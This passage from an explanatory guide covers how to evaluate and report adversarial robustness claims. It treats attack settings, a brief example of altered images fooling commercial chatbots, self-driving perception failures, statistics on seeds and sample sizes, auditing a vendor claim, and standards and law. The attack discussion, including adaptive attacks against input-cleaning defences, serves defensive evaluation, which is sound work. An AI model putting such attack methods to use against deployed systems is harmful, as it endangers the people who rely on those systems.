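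Results also depend on the attack settings. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found direct transfer less effective on commercial models, so it reports results on those models only for attacks that combine several substitute models with randomly varied inputs. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that altered images can also cause errors in the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. In one example, all three described a panda as a dog. Such examples show that the attack is possible, but they don't measure how often it succeeds.

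### Incidents on real roads

There is little evidence about attacks on vehicles in use. Apruzzese and colleagues found none in the AI Incident Database, but attacks could go unrecorded because an attacker can peel off a sticker before anyone investigates, and a projected image leaves no trace at the scene.

Investigators have documented serious perception failures that involved no attacker. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept changing her label between vehicle, bicycle and other, and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time, so it never correctly predicted her path.

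An attack that made a detector switch labels from frame to frame could cause the same kind of failure. The car's logs might look much the same either way, and investigators would then need the original camera images or the object itself to tell the two cases apart.

The stereo-camera weakness doesn't require an attacker either. Sara Rampazzi, who led that research, told the University of Florida that such patterns occur naturally, and a fence with regular stripes can have the same effect. A developer can look for this failure on ordinary roads by comparing the camera's depth estimates with lidar measurements wherever a repeating pattern appears.

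## Reporting a result and judging someone else's

A robustness figure is hard to interpret without the details of the test, and others can't check it properly without the model itself. Much of what follows on classifiers comes from the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which covers reporting as well as attacks.

### What to report for a classifier

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
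| Threat model: norm, budget, and the attacker's knowledge and goal | Otherwise no experiment could prove the claim wrong |
| Every attack, with its loss, steps, step size, restarts and code library | The same attack can be strong or weak depending on its settings |
| Number of test images and how the evaluator chose them | They determine the sampling error and any selection bias |
| Clean accuracy with the defence switched on | A defence that ruins ordinary performance may be useless |
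| Clean and attacked accuracy of the same model without the defence | They show what the defence costs and whether the attack works at all |
| Code and the exact weights tested | Other people can then try better attacks |

A defender may keep a few things secret, such as the random numbers drawn for each image. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the model. A fixed random vector added to every output fails this test, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

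Bunzel gives the example of a robust model with 84% clean accuracy. Without the undefended baseline, a buyer can't tell whether the defense lowered clean accuracy by two points or ten. The baseline also tests the attack code. If an attack at a standard budget leaves an undefended network with 40% accuracy, the attack is probably faulty.

Releasing weights saves other researchers a lot of work. When Athalye and colleagues tested the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. The released weights must be the ones that produced the published result, since a retrained copy may have a different accuracy.

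A defence that can refuse to classify an image could avoid every error by refusing everything, so the evaluator should also plot how many clean images it rejects at each setting of its threshold. When a paper compares its defence with an older one, it should use the older one's lowest known accuracy. If the older defence was first reported at 99% accuracy and a later attack cut that to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

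### Sampling error

If a classifier gets a share p of n randomly chosen test images right, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$p\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 70% is uncertain by about 9 points either way on 100 images, and by about 2.8 points on 1,000. The RobustBench record of 73.71%, measured on 10,000 images, is uncertain by about 0.9 points. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many images.

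This interval accounts only for the random choice of test images, not for the error from a weak attack, which testing more images can't reduce. If the attack is weak, a defence with a true robust accuracy of zero can still score 70% on 10,000 images, with a narrow interval.

### Comparing two models on the same images

Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 72% on the same 1,000 images. The scores are correlated, because an image that is easy for one model is usually easy for the other. If they were independent, the uncertainty on the difference would be about 4 points, and B's lead could easily be chance. Only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference.

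A paired comparison looks at the images on which the models disagree. If b images survive only on model B and c only on model A, the difference and its 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With b = 40 and c = 20, the lead is 2 points, give or take 1.5, so B is probably better. With b = 150 and c = 130, the lead is still 2 points, but the uncertainty is 3.3, so the test can't show which model is better. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so evaluators should also publish the image-by-image results, which are needed to tell the cases apart. Each result should record whether the image survived every attack. Otherwise, a paper may report that A is more robust to one attack and B to another, which reveals little about which model is more robust overall if one of the attacks is weak.

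Pairing helps only when the two sets of results tend to rise and fall together. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) makes this point about simulations in which two methods share the same random numbers. Starting both agents from the same positions should help, but sharing random numbers during training may not, because two training methods soon make different choices and see different data.

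### What to report for an agent

A report on an agent needs the threat model, attack settings, code and weights too, along with:

- **Training seeds.** A seed is the number that fixes a program's random draws. Readers need to know how many agents the developer trained from different seeds, and which of them the figures describe. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that choosing which seeds to report can bias a comparison.
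- **Episodes per agent.** An agent's return varies from one episode to the next, so the number of episodes determines how precisely the evaluator knows its average.
- **The strongest attack.** The headline should be the lowest average return under any attack, including learned attackers. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* ran hundreds of adversaries against each agent because two of its attacks depend heavily on their settings.
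- **Unattacked return.** A small drop under attack means little if the agent was poor to begin with. On Hopper, where an ordinary agent earned 3,168, one that Zhang and colleagues trained under constant attack dropped only from 6.1 to 3.6.

The word "seeds" needs checking because seeds can vary either the training or the test episodes. Mohan and colleagues used three seeds and 115,200 episodes for RoAd-RL, but the seeds varied only the test episodes, and all the episodes came from six trained agents.

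A "±" can mislead in the same way. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* gives an unattacked return of 3,632 ± 20 for the SA-PPO defence on HalfCheetah. The 20 is the variation over 50 episodes of one agent, the one with median robustness out of 21, so it doesn't estimate how much the return would change if the agent were retrained. When Li and colleagues trained 17 agents with the same defence on the same task, their median agent's return was 4,780, though their training settings may have differed.

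### Why a few training runs mislead

An agent collects its own training data, so a small difference early on can lead two runs of the same code to very different policies. If trained agents differ from one another with standard deviation σ_T, and one agent's episodes vary with standard deviation σ_E, the standard error for K agents and M episodes each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{KM}}$$

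If σ_T is 1,000 points and σ_E is 500, the standard error with 5 agents and 50 episodes each is 448. Increasing the episodes to 5,000 per agent lowers it only to 447, while training 20 agents with 50 episodes each lowers it to 224.

Training isn't always the main source of variation. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separated the effects of training seeds, test maps and evaluation noise for agents in generated worlds, and found that most of the variation in one common summary measure came from evaluation noise. Adding more training seeds would have been an inefficient way to make that measure more precise.

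In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The groups looked like two different algorithms (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split doesn't show how often this happens. But a team comparing two methods with five runs each sees only one split and can't tell whether it was a lucky one. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

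Results also depend on the implementation. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of one algorithm on HalfCheetah with the same network size and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Most published results on that benchmark came from three or five runs, but they estimate that a reliable median score takes 50 to 100. They recommend reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean because few teams can do that many runs. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores and gives a stable estimate with fewer runs. It is less suited to measuring robustness, because it discards the worst quarter of the scores, which may be the failures the evaluator is looking for. They also recommend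 reporting the full distribution of scores, which includes that quarter.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, gives more support for using few seeds. The average width of the confidence interval across its tasks fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and further seeds made little difference on most tasks. On two tasks, however, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

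No fixed number of seeds suits every comparison. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to measure s, the standard deviation of the difference between two methods. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is

$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

If s is 800 points, detecting a difference of 500 takes about 20 seeds, and detecting 250 takes about 80.

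*SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity and found that 38 didn't discuss multiple training runs. It recommends at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues describe common practice in reinforcement learning as producing weak statistical evidence.

### Auditing a claim

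Suppose a company advertises an image classifier with this invented line: "85% clean, 70% robust, 20-step PGD, 1,000 images, input-cleaning defence".

A reader can ask whether the cleaning step was on when the company measured "85% clean", and what the classifier scores without it. If it scores 95% without it, the defence lowers clean accuracy by ten points. Confidence in the result should fall if the company measured clean accuracy with the cleaning step off, because the 85% and the 70% would then describe different systems.

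A claim that a classifier with 85% clean accuracy is "70% robust" can't be interpreted without the dataset, norm and budget. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, it would be believable, since one network with similar clean accuracy has a proven robust accuracy of 66%. At 8/255, it would be extraordinary, because the classifier would keep 82% of its clean accuracy under attack, while the RobustBench record network keeps 79%. The 70% may also have a different denominator, since some researchers count only the images that the classifier got right before the attack. Robust accuracy over all the images would then be 70% of 85%, or 59.5%.

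To judge a result reported for "20-step PGD", a reader needs the loss, step size, number of restarts and code library, as well as the result with 200 steps. Few real attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so a short attack doesn't represent a realistic limit on an attacker. It's a bad sign if PGD with default settings was the only attack, or if the model was also trained with it.

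The "1,000 images" give a margin of error of 2.8 points if the company drew them at random. A reader needs to know whether it did, and whether it had already used them to tune the cleaner. If the company picked the images after seeing results, the formula for the margin of error doesn't apply.

The "input-cleaning defence" is the biggest worry. The question is whether the attacker targeted the cleaner and classifier together, using correct gradients or BPDA, and averaged over any randomness. Such an attack exposed PixelDefend's weakness, and Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in cleaners based on diffusion models, even when the classifier took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. The answers "You can't differentiate through our cleaner" and "attackers won't know it's there" should both lower confidence. The best answer would be that an outside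 team had the code and weights, designed its own attack on the whole system, and still measured about 70%.

Without these answers, the line supports only an upper bound. The true robust accuracy on similar images could be anywhere from zero to about 73%.

### Standards and law

None of the main official documents sets a minimum robust accuracy.

NIST's 2025 report, AI 100-2, is a voluntary guide to the types of attack and defence. It recommends testing defences against strong adaptive attacks, but it has no pass mark.

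The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessing it. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, such as those used by the verifiers in VNN-COMP. The developer still has to decide which inputs to cover and what result is good enough.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The article names adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It doesn't specify a norm, budget, attack or score. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the provider tested, so a buyer can look for it there.

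These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly.

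A legal threshold would be hard to write because it would have to specify a threat model and a test. Cinà and colleagues warn that a certificate based on a faulty attack may be invalid. For now, a buyer who wants a particular level of robustness has to put it in the contract. The contract could, for example, require at least 60% accuracy on 10,000 agreed images under AutoAttack and an adaptive attack by an independent team, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.
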